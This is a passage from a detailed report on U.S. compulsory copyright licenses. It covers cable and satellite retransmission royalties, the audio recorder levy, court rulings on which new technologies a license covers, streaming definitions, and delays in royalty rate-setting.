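Songwriters could have earned less under a simpler formula. With only the revenue test and the floor, the royalty on the $12 bundle would have been 33 cents instead of 72. The label test for bundles also had no cap, and a $1.10 cap would have reduced the royalty to 35 cents.

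## The cable and satellite television licenses

Cable systems also pay a percentage of their revenue to carry broadcast stations from other cities. Congress designed the charge in 1976 around limits the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator, placed on cable at the time. The FCC repealed those limits in 1980, but what a cable system owes still depends on them.

### How cable carried programs for free

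The first cable systems were shared antennas for places where home antennas gave poor reception (Congressional Research Service, 1983). Clarksburg and Fairmont, in West Virginia, had no local television station until 1957. The Fortnightly Corporation ran cable systems in both towns and paid nothing for the programs it relayed, so United Artists sued it for copyright infringement.

*Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists* (1968) depended on whether a cable system "performed" the programs it carried, because the 1909 Copyright Act gave copyright owners control over public performances. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that broadcasters perform and viewers do not. It classed the cable system with the viewers because the system did little more than improve its customers' reception.

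This reasoning fitted a shared antenna better than a system that imported stations its customers could never have picked up. In a case that program producers had begun in 1964, an appeals court held that a cable system performed a program when it brought in a distant signal, but not when it relayed one already present in the community. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the distinction in *Teleprompter v. CBS* (1974), which left cable systems free to import stations without paying.

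Meanwhile the FCC limited how many distant stations a cable system could import. The D.C. Circuit's *National Cable Television Association, Inc. v. Copyright Royalty Tribunal* (1983) summarizes the FCC's 1972 rules. In the 50 largest television markets, a cable system could carry three network stations and three independents. The limit on independents fell to two in the next 50 markets and one in smaller markets. A second rule, syndicated exclusivity, let a local station that had bought exclusive rights to a program make the cable system black out that program on a distant channel.

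### The 1976 formula

As with piano rolls, Congress gave owners a right to payment and took away their veto in the same Act. It thought bargaining between cable operators and individual program owners would cost too much. Operators could carry whatever the FCC allowed if they paid a royalty on distant stations' non-network programs. Congress charged nothing for local stations because it saw no evidence that relaying them hurt program owners. It also exempted network programs from the royalty, since the networks already paid for a national audience.

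Small systems pay under simpler rules. A larger system starts its calculation with its gross receipts for the half-year from services that include broadcast stations. The U.S. Copyright Office says these receipts include payments for any other package customers must buy to get the stations, and for any equipment they need to receive them.

The system then counts its distant signal equivalents. An independent station counts as 1.0, and a network or noncommercial educational station as 0.25. Congress based the lower figure for network stations on its 1976 estimate that only about a quarter of their programming came from outside the network.

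Finally, the system applies a percentage to each equivalent. The original rates were 0.675 percent of receipts for the first, 0.425 percent for each of the next three and 0.2 percent for any others. A system with $1 million in half-yearly receipts and two distant independents owed

$1,000,000 × (0.675% + 0.425%) = $11,000.

If the second station had been a network affiliate, it would have added a quarter of 0.425 percent, for a total of about $7,813. A system with no distant stations still owed the first 0.675 percent, so adding one independent station did not raise its fee.

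The Copyright Royalty Tribunal soon raised the first two percentages to 0.799 and 0.503 to reflect inflation and subscription prices, which brought the cable system's bill for carrying two independent stations to $13,020. By late 2005 the percentages were 1.013 and 0.668, according to the federal regulation *Royalty fee for compulsory license for secondary transmission by cable systems*, and the same system would have owed $16,810.

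Gross receipts are a poor measure of what a distant station contributes. If an operator adds twenty cable channels to its basic package and doubles the price from $10 to $20 a month, the royalty for each distant station also doubles. Yet the station has not changed and may now attract fewer viewers.

### The 3.75 percent rate

The FCC's repeal of both rules took effect in June 1981. Congress had foreseen that the FCC might change its limits and had authorized the Tribunal to set a "reasonable" rate for any distant stations that became available as a result. Stations allowed under the old limits would stay on the cheaper schedule.

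The National Cable Television Association, the operators' trade group, also wanted the new rate to stay close to that schedule. Its economist, Park, modeled supply and demand for distant stations and arrived at similar prices. The Tribunal found his work useless because his data came from a time when cable carried a very different mix of stations and because he acknowledged errors in his study.

Program owners asked for 5 percent of receipts, based on what television stations and sports networks paid for programs. The Tribunal recognized that this comparison was also weak, because a television station earns money from advertising and chooses its own programs, while a cable operator must carry a distant station's schedule unchanged. But the owners' prices came from real transactions. In 1982 the Tribunal adjusted them downward and set a rate of 3.75 percent for each newly permitted equivalent,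 with no discount for additional ones.

If the system in the example added a third independent that the old limits would have excluded, the extra charge would be

$1,000,000 × 3.75% = $37,500,

and the total would rise from $13,020 to $50,520. Under the old schedule, the third station would have cost $5,030. For a subscriber paying $10 a month, the new rate comes to 37.5 cents a month for one station, against about 5 cents before.

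The cable association appealed and lost. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the Tribunal had in essence tried to "split the difference." She accepted this because the Tribunal had little guidance from Congress, no staff to do its own research, and poor evidence. But the midpoint between the owners' 5 percent and the 0.503 percent on the existing schedule is about 2.75 percent. The Tribunal's figure was much closer to what the owners wanted, and it published no calculation to explain this.

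The Tribunal also charged cable systems for the loss of blackout protection. It accepted evidence that when a cable system imported a program that a local station had already bought, the station lost viewers and advertising, and then offered less for programs. The Tribunal therefore added a surcharge, in the 100 largest markets, to the royalty on stations that the old limits had allowed.

### Carriage and the superstations

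The association told the court that cable systems would not carry the newly permitted stations at 3.75 percent, and that the Copyright Royalty Tribunal had therefore in effect restored the FCC's barrier. But some systems did pay the new rate, and the Tribunal received that money in its 1983 royalty fund. The payments do not show how many stations operators dropped or decided not to add.

Operators were considering dropping some stations. Congress had delayed the new rate from January 1 to March 15, 1983. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Compulsory License for Cable Systems* (1984) records that in December 1982 the association asked the Office how long a system would have to pay for a station it dropped before March 15.

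The rate mattered especially to superstations because they needed distant cable systems to add them. These were independent stations, such as WTBS in Atlanta and WGN in Chicago, that satellites relayed across the country. Turner Broadcasting, which owned WTBS, asked for a separate fee schedule or an exemption for national superstations. The Tribunal thought the evidence was too weak to justify either, and the court agreed.

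A cable system paid about half a percent of its receipts to carry a superstation within the old limit and 3.75 percent to carry one beyond it. Operators therefore had a reason to fill the cheaper slots with the stations their customers valued most and add no others. That probably helped established superstations and made it harder for new ones to get carried.

### A formula that outlived its rules

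To apply the new rate, operators had to determine which stations were newly permitted. The U.S. Copyright Office told them to begin with what they had carried before the repeal. If that did not settle the matter, they had to determine what the FCC would have allowed on June 24, 1981. The same test applied to systems that did not exist on that date, and it remains in the regulations. An operator that starts a cable system today may still have to work out how many distant stations it could have carried under rules that the FCC repealed in 1980.

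The results differ widely by location. The table shows what a system with $1 million in half-yearly receipts would have owed in late 1983 for carrying three distant independent stations. The amounts are for an area with no independent stations of its own and a system with no special permission from the FCC.

| Location of the cable system | Stations within the old limit | Stations charged 3.75% | Royalty, including surcharge |
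|---|---|---|---|
| Outside any television market | 3 | 0 | $18,050 |
| 50 largest markets | 3 | 0 | $31,580 |
| Next 50 markets | 2 | 1 | $55,410 |
| Smaller markets | 1 | 2 | $82,990 |

The system in a small market owes more than four times as much as one just outside it, even though both carry the same three stations and earn the same revenue. The FCC had allowed fewer imported stations in small markets, and the Tribunal's rate charges more for stations above that limit, so the gap does not reflect any difference in the value of the programs.

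The weight given to network stations is also out of date. The cable formula counts each one as 0.25 because Congress estimated that about a quarter of what they broadcast came from outside the network. By 1992 an arbitration panel had found that the share was about half, which by the same logic would make the weight 0.5, but the formula still uses 0.25.

Mergers between cable systems created another problem, known as phantom signals. Suppose an operator served two adjoining towns that each brought in $500,000, and carried a newly permitted station in only one of them. If the towns counted as a single system, the operator owed 3.75 percent of $1 million, or $37,500, half of it for customers who could not watch the station. Congress fixed this in 2010 by letting operators calculate the royalty separately for groups of subscribers who receive different stations.

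### Satellite television and the 27-cent rate

In 1988 Congress created a similar license for satellite carriers but with a simpler charge, a fixed number of cents per subscriber per month for each station. Carriers could send superstations to any home, but they could send a network station only to an "unserved household," one that could not receive that network's local affiliate with a rooftop antenna and had not recently received it by cable.

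Congress set the first satellite rates at 12 cents for a superstation and 3 cents for a network station, close to what cable systems were paying. Arbitrators raised them in 1992. Two years later Congress told the next panel to set rates at fair market value, which the arbitrators interpreted as the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Rate Adjustment for the Satellite Carrier Compulsory License* (1997) explains how the panel arrived at a rate. Linda McLaughlin, a witness for the Public Broadcasting Service, used the fees that cable and satellite companies paid for twelve popular cable channels, including CNN, ESPN and MTV. The average fee was 24 cents per subscriber in 1995, and an industry forecast put it at 26 cents in 1997, 27 in 1998 and 28 in 1999. The panel adopted the middle figure, 27 cents, for both superstations and network stations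 because nobody had shown that network stations were worth less.

The carriers wanted two deductions. A cable channel delivers its signal to the companies that distribute it, but a satellite carrier has to collect a broadcast station's signal itself, at an average cost of about 10 cents per subscriber. Cable channels also give distributors some advertising time to sell, worth about 8 cents, while a carrier must relay a broadcast station unaltered. With both deductions the rate would have been

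27 − 10 − 8 = 9 cents,

slightly less than the 9.8 cents that cable systems paid for a superstation by the carriers' estimate.

The panel refused both. On advertising, the owners' experts testified that channels charged the same fee whether or not a distributor sold the time, and the carriers' economist declined to contradict them. The panel's reasoning on delivery is less convincing. It relied on testimony that satellite companies with higher costs could not get lower prices from cable channels. But a channel that gives no discount for a distributor's higher costs might still charge less if it stopped delivering its own signal.

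The panel never saw some of the best evidence, the fees that satellite carriers themselves paid to cable channels. The owners had wanted to use those fees for comparison, but the carriers' trade association refused to disclose them, then argued that nobody could extract a meaningful price from the contracts. McLaughlin's average covered all distributors, mostly cable companies.

The Librarian of Congress approved the rate, which took effect in January 1998. For network stations, it was 4.5 times the previous rate and about 11 times the carriers' estimate of what their cable competitors paid. By October, bills to change the compulsory licenses were pending in Congress (Schrader, 1998, *Television Satellite and Cable Retransmission of Broadcast Video Programming*). The Satellite Home Viewer Improvement Act of 1999 cut the superstation rate by 30 percent and the network rate by 45 percent.

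| Rate set in | Superstation (cents) | Network station (cents) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 12 | 3 | Approximate cable royalties |
| 1992 | 17.5, or 14 if cable blackout rules would not have applied | 6 | Arbitration, guided by cable royalties |
| 1997 | 27 | 27 | Arbitration, at fair market value |
| 1999 | 18.9 | 14.85 | Act of Congress |

In 1994 Congress asked for satellite rates based on market prices, but in 1999 it cut the rates the panel had set. The panel had compared satellite carriers with other buyers of programming, as the law seemed to require. But the carriers competed for subscribers with cable systems, which paid less for the same stations under an older formula. Charging only satellite carriers a market price gave cable an advantage. Even after the cuts, satellite carriers paid almost twice the estimated cable price for a superstation.

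### The case for private bargaining

The U.S. Copyright Office had reviewed both licenses in 1992 and 1997 before Congress asked it to do so again. The Office's 2008 *SHVERA § 109 Report* recommended repealing both, after a temporary five-year license to avoid a sudden loss of channels. A 2011 report again favored phasing out the licenses for distant stations by a fixed date, but it left those for local stations until later.

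The economic argument starts from the cable channels that the arbitrators had used as a benchmark. By 2008 cable and satellite companies could get more than 500 channels without a compulsory license. A channel buys the rights to its programs, including the right to let distributors carry them, and sells the whole package in one contract. The Office called this sublicensing and thought broadcast stations could do the same.

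Concern about transaction costs led Congress to create the cable license, but stations could reduce those costs by acting as intermediaries. If 50 owners supply a station's programs and 1,000 cable operators want to carry it, separate bargaining could require 50,000 contracts. If the station acts as an intermediary, it needs 50 contracts with owners and 1,000 with operators, for a total of 1,050. The station already has to sign the contracts with owners to broadcast the programs.

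Without a compulsory license, a station would have to clear the rights to every program it shows to distant viewers. An operator cannot replace one film on a distant channel with something else, so an owner who refuses permission can block the whole schedule or demand a high price. Cable channels avoid this problem by choosing programs whose national rights they can buy. A local station chooses programs for its own city and may gain too little from a few thousand distant viewers to justify paying more for the programs, so those viewers would probably lose the station.

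The Office replied that the licenses had held back sublicensing. A station has little reason to buy national rights when cable operators can carry its programs without them. The absence of private deals therefore does not prove they would be too expensive. The Office also pointed to the internet, where networks and stations were already privately licensing programs to websites.

The Copyright Office's main evidence on price was TBS, formerly WTBS, whose fee rose markedly once it operated outside the license. The increase supports the Office's view that the regulated royalties were below market rates, but it overstates the difference. As an ordinary cable channel, TBS could offer operators advertising time, which a retransmitted station could not, so part of the higher fee may have paid for that time.

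Transaction costs therefore justify compulsory licensing better for small and little-watched stations than for superstations. They also don't determine how the royalty should be calculated. If Congress kept the cable license, the Office wanted it to replace the percentage of receipts with a flat fee per subscriber. This would eliminate distant signal equivalents and the old market limits, and operators would no longer owe more for a station when they raised the price of a package. The amount of the fee would still have to be set, and the 1997 case had shown how hard it was to agree on one.

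### The license that remains

Congress repealed neither license. Copyright owners and satellite carriers jointly proposed rates for the satellite license in 2010, and the Copyright Royalty Judges adopted them without opposition. The rates have since risen with consumer prices and reached 37 cents for homes and 76 cents for commercial establishments in 2026, according to the Copyright Royalty Board (2025).

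Satellite carriers now have less use for distant stations. A separate license lets them relay local stations within the stations' own markets without paying a royalty, and by 2008 they offered local network stations in more than 175 markets. When Congress made the distant-station license permanent in 2019, it limited the use of network stations mainly to recreational vehicles, commercial trucks and places without a local affiliate of a network.

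The judges announced a 3.9 percent increase for 2027. They apply each increase to the previous year's rounded rate and then round to the nearest cent, so the charge for homes rises from 37 cents to 38, or 2.7 percent. These rounding differences can add up over several years, unlike those in the mechanical royalty.

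## Deciding which new technologies a license covers

Congress had to write a second television license in 1988 because satellite carriers did not fit the one it had written for cable. Every compulsory license describes a technology or an activity, and if people move to something outside that description, the rate no longer applies. In 1908, the Supreme Court had shown how much depends on a definition when it decided that a piano roll was not a copy of a song.

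### A levy on recorders that left out computers

Each copy of a cassette sounds worse than the tape it was made from. In 1987 Sony introduced digital audio tape, which let people make perfect copies, even from other copies. *The Past is Prologue* (Elliott Peters, 2025) describes the compromise that record companies and manufacturers reached in Athens in 1989. Digital recorders would let people copy an original but not a copy, and the record companies would ask Congress for a royalty on the machines. The deal gave songwriters nothing, so the lyricist Sammy Cahn and several publishers sued Sony. The settlement led to the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

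The Act put a levy on equipment, since nobody could collect from millions of people copying music at home. Manufacturers and importers paid 2 percent of the wholesale price on digital recorders and 3 percent on blank digital media. In return, copyright owners could no longer sue over consumers' noncommercial copying with audio recorders, including copying onto analog cassettes, although the levy covered only digital products.

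Congress prepared for recorder prices to rise, but they fell. *Title 17* of the federal code sets a minimum royalty of $1 and a maximum of $8 for a single recorder, and lets copyright owners seek a higher maximum if more than 20 percent of payments reach it. Hull (2002), in *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992*, estimated that by 2000 a typical home CD recorder, with a wholesale price of about $300, brought in $6. Raising the royalty percentage would have taken another act of Congress.

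The levy's definitions did more damage than its rate. The levy applied only to machines whose recording function was meant primarily to copy a "digital musical recording" for private use. Congress defined such a recording as an object that held only sounds and material incidental to them. A compact disc qualified, but a computer's hard drive did not, because it also held programs. The levy did not cover the computer itself because its recording function was mainly for data.

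In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable player that held an hour of music in MP3 format and could receive files only from a personal computer. The record companies' trade association sued to stop its sale and to collect the levy. The trial judge refused to stop sales but thought the Act covered the Rio, because otherwise any manufacturer could avoid the levy by passing music through a computer first.

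In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999), the appeals court disagreed. Judge O'Scannlain accepted that manufacturers might avoid the levy this way, but wrote that "the Act seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole." The required copying control would not have limited copying either, because MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes. A recorder with the control treated a file without codes as an original, which other machines could then copy, while the Rio could not pass its files on at all.

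The levy's income nevertheless grew for a while because home CD recorders reached consumers in 1999. Hull gives the receipts through 2000, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Financial Statement for Compulsory Licenses* gives those for 2001.

| Year | Levy receipts |
|---|---|
| 1992 (one quarter) | $118,227 |
| 1993 | $517,581 |
| 1994 | $520,505 |
| 1995 | $468,890 |
| 1996 | $370,993 |
| 1997 | $878,358 |
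| 1998 | $1,449,806 |
| 1999 | $3,408,610 |
| 2000 | $5,425,765 |
| 2001 | $3,703,470 |

Hull, whose figures ended in 2000, thought the Act was reviving, but receipts fell by almost a third the next year. Even the 2000 total was tiny compared with the losses that copyright owners attributed to home taping. Hull used a 1988 survey to estimate lost sales of about $3.2 billion a year. That figure relies on people's guesses about what they would have bought, so it is probably too high. But even if the true loss was only a tenth as large, the levy's receipts in 2000 were less than 2 percent of it.

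Consumers had little reason to buy the products that carried the levy. A blank "music" disc differed from a data disc only in its coding, and a computer could record on either. A computer could also fit about 200 compressed tracks on a disc, compared with about fifteen for a stand-alone recorder. In Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026), a former librarian recalls that five music discs cost about as much as 50 data discs. A 3 percent levy cannot explain a tenfold difference, so the levy probably drove few people away.

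Songwriters' and publishers' groups argued over how to divide their third of the levy receipts for 1995 to 1998 until arbitrators decided, and the U.S. Copyright Office made the final payment for 1995 to 1999, $592,390, in June 2001. Receipts for 2016 did not cover the cost of managing the funds, so the Copyright Royalty Board (2017) stopped accepting filings about how to distribute them. The judges hoped that more money might come from pending lawsuits over car stereos that copied CDs onto a built-in hard drive, but in 2020 the D.C. Circuit held that the Act did not cover those devices either. Congress never repealed the levy, and the Board invited claims for 2025 royalties in January and February 2026 (Copyright Royalty Board, *Royalty Claims*).

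Congress knowingly left computers out of the Act, although Authors Alliance blames the failure on legislators who did not understand that any digital device can handle music. The Senate committee acknowledged in its report, which O'Scannlain quotes, that a machine might be able to record music and still fall outside the Act. Including computers would have caused a different problem. If one computer buyer in ten copied music, an $8 levy on every computer would raise $80 for each buyer who did, and $72 of it would come from buyers who did not.

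### Internet television and the cable license

Congress used broader language for cable television, defining a cable system as a facility that receives broadcast signals and sends them to paying subscribers by "wires, cables, microwave, or other communications channels." In 2010 a Seattle company called ivi began streaming broadcast stations to subscribers across the country and argued that the internet was one of those other channels. It wanted the compulsory license but maintained that it was not a cable system under communications law, which requires cable systems to get many stations' consent before carrying them.

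The Second Circuit ruled against ivi in 2012. It found the license's wording unclear and looked to its purpose, which was to help people receive television through local systems. The court also deferred to the Copyright Office's long-held position that internet services did not qualify.

Aereo tried to avoid needing a license. It gave each subscriber the use of a tiny antenna and made a separate recording of each program for each viewer, so that every transmission would count as private. In 2014 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Aereo was performing the programs publicly. The majority reasoned that Aereo closely resembled the cable systems Congress had brought under copyright in 1976, after *Fortnightly* and *Teleprompter*.

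Aereo then argued that if it resembled a cable system, it should have a cable system's license. The Copyright Office and a federal judge in New York rejected the argument, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy that November. A similar service, FilmOn, persuaded a California judge in 2015 that it could qualify, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in 2017, again giving weight to the Copyright Office's view.

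Aereo's treatment seems inconsistent, because the courts found it similar enough to cable to need permission but still denied it the cable license. The courts did have a practical reason to keep online services out. The cable royalty depends on which stations are distant from a system's customers and on the television market the system serves. For a service with subscribers in every city, nearly every station is distant from nearly everyone, and no single market applies. A judge who admitted ivi would have had to apply a formula that was already out of date for cable and did not fit a nationwide online service.

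The Second Circuit relied on a doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and the Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. The earlier decisions stand, but a court elsewhere in the country would have to interpret the definition for itself.

### How much choice makes streaming interactive

Internet radio can use the compulsory license for recordings, but an "interactive" service needs each label's permission. The 1995 law that gave labels a performance royalty defined a service as interactive if it let a listener request a particular recording or sent the listener a program "specially created" for that person.

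The first test is easy to apply, but the second is not, because a station that learns from one listener's habits is in an ordinary sense creating a program for that listener. About ten years after the 1995 Act, the staffs of two senators invited the labels and the streaming services to agree on a better definition. Peters, who took part on the labels' side, reports that the talks failed.

The courts had to decide whether LAUNCHcast, an internet radio service that Yahoo had bought, was interactive. Its users named artists and genres they liked, rated songs, skipped some and banned others, and the service built each of them a station. The labels sued in 2001, lost before a jury and appealed. In 2009 the Second Circuit held that LAUNCHcast was noninteractive as a matter of law. The court reasoned that Congress wanted to protect record sales, and that LAUNCHcast's users could not predict its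 selections well enough to stop buying music.

Many people in the industry thought the court had rewritten the definition to cover only playing songs on demand. The labels' appeal also made their position worse, because the appeals court's ruling set a precedent for other services, whereas a jury's verdict would have applied to only one.

Services could now personalize a station heavily as long as listeners couldn't choose the next song. Pandora let people start a station from a song they liked and then played similar music, but it did not play that song on request, and it limited skips. These restrictions were partly meant to make the product less convenient, so that a listener who wanted a particular song still had to buy it or use a service that had negotiated with the labels. Pandora began offering replays and more skips to paying subscribers in 2016, under direct agreements with labels.

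A 2012 amendment to India's Copyright Act lets broadcasters use music without the owner's consent at a rate set by a tribunal. Wynk, a streaming app owned by the telephone company Airtel, claimed this license after talks with the record label Tips failed. The Bombay High Court ruled in 2019 that the license covered only radio and television, and an appeal bench upheld the decision in 2022. The government had taken the view in a memorandum that internet broadcasting qualified, but the court did not consider itself bound by it. Wynk also let users download songs for offline listening, which is hard to describe as broadcasting. American law also denies on-demand services a compulsory license for recordings, but the Indian ruling went further by excluding internet radio as well.

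### Why FM radio pays nothing for recordings

American broadcast radio has the opposite advantage, because it can play recordings without paying the labels. At the 2002 rate, a webcaster with an average audience of 1,000 owed about $92,000 a year in royalties for recordings, while an FM station with the same audience would have owed none for its over-the-air broadcasts.

Webcasters also accept limits on what they play. The main ones, listed in Reid's *The Power of Music* (2012), bar a webcaster from playing more than two songs in a row from one album, three in a row by one artist, or four by one artist within three hours. FM stations have no such limits. Reid argues that the rules violate webcasters' freedom of speech. A webcaster can avoid them by making its own deals with labels, but then it loses the guarantee that every recording will be available.

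If airplay sells records, as Congress assumed, internet radio may sell them too. The case for treating the two differently depends on whether webcasting replaces more sales than it generates, but the exemption is based on how music is transmitted rather than on evidence of its effect on sales.

The American Music Fairness Act would bring broadcast stations under the license that webcasters use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *On the Radio*, it would cap payments for stations with annual revenue below $1.5 million, unless their owner takes in more than $10 million. A rival resolution, the Local Radio Freedom Act, opposes any new charge on stations for playing recordings. The Copyright Society's *Copyright-Related Administrative and Legislative Developments in 2025* records that the House and Senate versions of the Fairness Act went to their Judiciary committees in January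 2025. Stations were still exempt in early December 2026, and both versions will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

The bill would also require the Copyright Royalty Board to consider how airplay affects other income from recordings. If airplay does increase record sales, the Board's judges could set a low rate and revise it as the evidence changed, whereas the exemption keeps the rate at zero regardless of the evidence.

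### Narrow and functional definitions

A narrow definition that names particular equipment or companies is relatively easy to apply, but it can become outdated as the market changes. Some of the narrowest categories depend on the 1998 cut-off date for older services (Levy, Mustico and colleagues, *No Advance Permission Required*, 2024). No new competitor can join these categories, however similar its product.

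A functional definition describes what a service does, so it can include technology that nobody has invented yet. But people will disagree about which functions matter. In 1995, the Senate committee asked courts to interpret the law according to its purposes if the wording failed to anticipate new technology. The Second Circuit considered those purposes in the LAUNCHcast case, eight years after the labels sued, and the losing side still thought the court had ignored the text.

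Functional wording does not guarantee broad coverage either. One version of the 1992 recorder bill covered machines "now known or later developed," but it also had the primary-purpose test. Computers would have escaped the levy under that version too because of what people used them for, regardless of when they were invented.

Who is harmed by a bad definition depends on the rule that applies outside it. The Rio fell outside the levy, so Diamond could sell it without paying, and copyright owners lost the money. Aereo fell outside the cable license, so it needed permission it could not get and had to close. Technology companies therefore argue for defining levies narrowly and licenses broadly, and copyright owners argue the reverse.

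Uncertainty is also riskier for a company that hopes to use a license than for a manufacturer that may owe the recorder levy. If the company wrongly assumes the license covers it, it may owe up to $150,000 for each work it willfully infringed. A manufacturer that wrongly withholds the levy owes the unpaid amount plus up to 50% more, or at most $2,500 a device if the copyright owner chooses fixed damages for a missing copying control. A cautious company may stay out of a market that a functional definition would have let it enter, leaving that market to companies willing to risk a lawsuit.

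Regular review could correct some of these mistakes, but the United States reviews prices far more often than the definitions of what a license covers. Only Congress can amend the statute, so the Copyright Royalty Judges cannot add computers to the recorder levy or online services to the cable license, even when the market has changed.

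## How long rate decisions take, and who bears the delay

American judges review most rates every five years, but a new rate can arrive long after the market has changed. Some of the delay comes before a case opens, some while judges and courts decide it, and some while companies work out what they owe.

### Before a case opens

Spotify began reporting its Premium plans as bundles in March 2024, fourteen months into a five-year rate period. The judges started the next streaming case around the beginning of 2026, and its rates will apply from January 2028. If they decide to treat bundles differently, the new rule will take effect almost four years after Spotify's change. A company that redesigns its product in the first month of a rate period can expect to pay royalties under the old formula for nearly five years.

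The evidence also gets old. For the 2018 to 2022 streaming rates, the judges used download prices from 2015 and 2016 as a guide to the lowest reasonable royalty. By 2022 those prices were at least six years old, and they would have been just as old had the case finished on time.

### Seven and a half years to set five years of rates

The streaming case finished after the period it covered.

| Date | Event |
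|---|---|
| January 5, 2016 | The judges open the case |
| January 1, 2018 | The rate period begins |
| January 27, 2018 | The judges issue an initial decision |
| November 5, 2018 | They issue a final decision, with one important change |
| February 5, 2019 | The decision appears in the Federal Register |
| August 7, 2020 | A federal appeals court sets aside the rates |
| July 1, 2022 | The judges rule again on the main issues |
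| December 31, 2022 | The rate period ends |
| August 10, 2023 | The final rates appear in the Federal Register |
| February 9, 2024 | Services' deadline for correcting past payments |
| September 2024 | Processing of the corrections for 2021 and 2022 begins |

The services, the publishers and a songwriter who represented himself all challenged the 2018 decision. In *Johnson v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2020), the D.C. Circuit accepted three of the services' objections.

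The most important problem was lack of notice. Under the earlier rates, eight of the ten categories of service had a cap on the test based on payments to record labels. The judges removed all the caps and raised the percentages. Nobody had proposed this combination before or during the hearing. Google had suggested removing the caps, but only after the evidence closed, and only if the rate was 15 percent of label payments instead of the 26.2 percent the judges chose. So the services had no chance to submit evidence against the new structure. The court told the judges to reopen the evidence if they still wanted that structure, and did not decide whether it was reasonable.

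The court also held that the judges had not adequately explained why they rejected the previous settlement as a benchmark.

The remaining objection concerned bundles. Suppose a $12 bundle contains music that sells for $10 on its own and another product that sells for $5. In their initial decision, the judges subtracted the other product's price, leaving $7 of music revenue. After the publishers objected, the judges switched to the price of the music alone, $10, because the services had not supplied better evidence. The court found that the judges had identified no legal authority for making this change after their initial decision. The current formula, which divides the bundle's price in proportion to the standalone prices, would give $8.

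The second round was slow even though the parties agreed to forgo live testimony. Sixteen months after the ruling, the judges asked for comments on an alternative structure, and they heard oral argument in March 2022. They kept the most publicized rate, which rose from 11.4 percent of revenue in 2018 to 15.1 percent in 2022. Otherwise they restored the older structure, including its caps, and returned to the initial definition of bundle revenue. The two sides then argued over the wording of the regulations and the label percentages for nine types of service, as the Copyright Royalty Board recounts. By the time the judges finished, the Copyright Royalty Board (2022) had already issued its rule setting the rates for 2023 to 2027, two days before that period began.

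### Paying the difference

Songwriters and publishers received the older, lower rates while the second round was pending, according to the NMPA's *Phonorecords III Remand Upholds 15.1% Rate Increase, Reduces Some Protections* (2022), a statement from the publishers' association. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) later totaled the corrections. Billboard's *Songwriters & Publishers Due Nearly $400M After Final Streaming Royalty Rate Determination* (2024) reports that streaming services had underpaid by $419.2 million for 2021 and 2022, including about $281 million in mechanical royalties and $137.8 million in performance royalties. The services had also overpaid by $28.8 million for 2018 to 2020 on songs whose owners they had not identified, so the net underpayment was about $390 million.

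That total leaves out corrections for 2018 to 2020 on songs whose owners were known, because services paid those royalties without going through the Collective, which began operating in 2021. It may overstate the new money, since people at the services said they had already paid the performance royalties. Without those royalties, the total is about $252 million. Several services missed the deadline, and the Collective expected their reports to add $10 million to $15 million. Late fees accrued every month until those services paid, according to *Publishers and Songwriters Are Due Hundreds of Millions in Additional Royalties* (2024).

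Songwriters could hardly have planned around these back payments. Before the Collective published its figures, the Recording Academy told them that some reports put the total at up to $200 million. The corrections for 2021 and 2022 reached the Collective's payment system only in September 2024, according to the MLC's *2024 Annual Royalty Recap*. At 5 percent interest, someone owed $100 in September 2021 would have needed about $116 by then to make up for the delay.

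Some royalties from the period were still unpaid more than a year later. The MLC's *December 2025 Historical Royalties Update* (2025) records a first payment of $423,000 for songs played on iHeart in those years. By then, the MLC had paid out nearly 58 percent of the $397 million in older unmatched royalties that services handed over in 2021. Slow rate-setting only partly explains the delay, because the MLC also has to work out who owns each song.

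Whether new rates are backdated determines who bears the cost of a late decision. Without backdating, whichever side prefers the old rate gains from every month of delay. Every service in the appeal except Spotify argued that the new rates could not apply before they were published. Under the statute's default rule, the increase would have started on April 1, 2019, and songwriters would have lost it for the first fifteen months. The court rejected the argument because all sides had agreed years earlier that the rates would start in January 2018. Backdating protected the songwriters, but it meant services had sold subscriptions without knowing what the music would cost.

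### Delays that had nothing to do with the price

The third webcasting case, which covered 2011 to 2015, had to be decided twice because the first judges had been improperly appointed. The Librarian of Congress had appointed them and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit held that officials with that much power and protection must be nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. The court let the Librarian remove the judges at will from then on, which made them subordinate enough for him to appoint, but it threw out the rates because the judges who set them had held office unlawfully. New judges reviewed the case and set rates again, and the court upheld their decision in an opinion by Chief Judge Garland (2015), in the last year of the rate period. Congress had worried about the same part of the Constitution when it designed the earlier tribunals,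 but the defect remained for seven years after the Board replaced them.

Even an agreement can take a long time to become law. SoundExchange and College Broadcasters, which represents student stations, settled on webcasting rates for educational stations from 2026 to 2030. The Copyright Royalty Board's judges published the proposal in October 2024 and received one comment, from a non-participant. They had almost no discretion to reject the deal and described adopting it as mainly a "ministerial function," but their final rule did not appear until March 10, 2026, according to *Determination of Rates and Terms for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings* (2026). The rates applied from January 1, and the stations' $800 minimum fee was due by January 31. The delay probably did little harm, because stations had known the proposed fee for more than a year.

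### Canada's backlog

In Canada, societies representing copyright owners propose royalty rates, called tariffs, and the Copyright Board approves or changes them. *Canada's Copyright Tariff Setting Process*, a 2015 study by the law professor de Beer, examined 852 approved tariffs covering 1999 to 2013. On average, the Board approved a tariff 3.5 years after it was filed and 2.2 years after the start of the first year it covered.

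These averages leave out the slowest cases, another 209 tariffs for the same years that were still waiting after an average of 5.3 years. If the Board had approved them all on the day de Beer counted them, the overall average would have risen to about 3.9 years. Many of the approved tariffs were also uncontroversial, since only 28 percent had a hearing. Excess Copyright's *The Canadian Copyright Board* (2016), a blog post by a lawyer who has fought the Board's levies on digital devices, argues that contested tariffs often take at least six years, not counting any court challenge. De Beer's figures for cases with hearings come to a little over four years.

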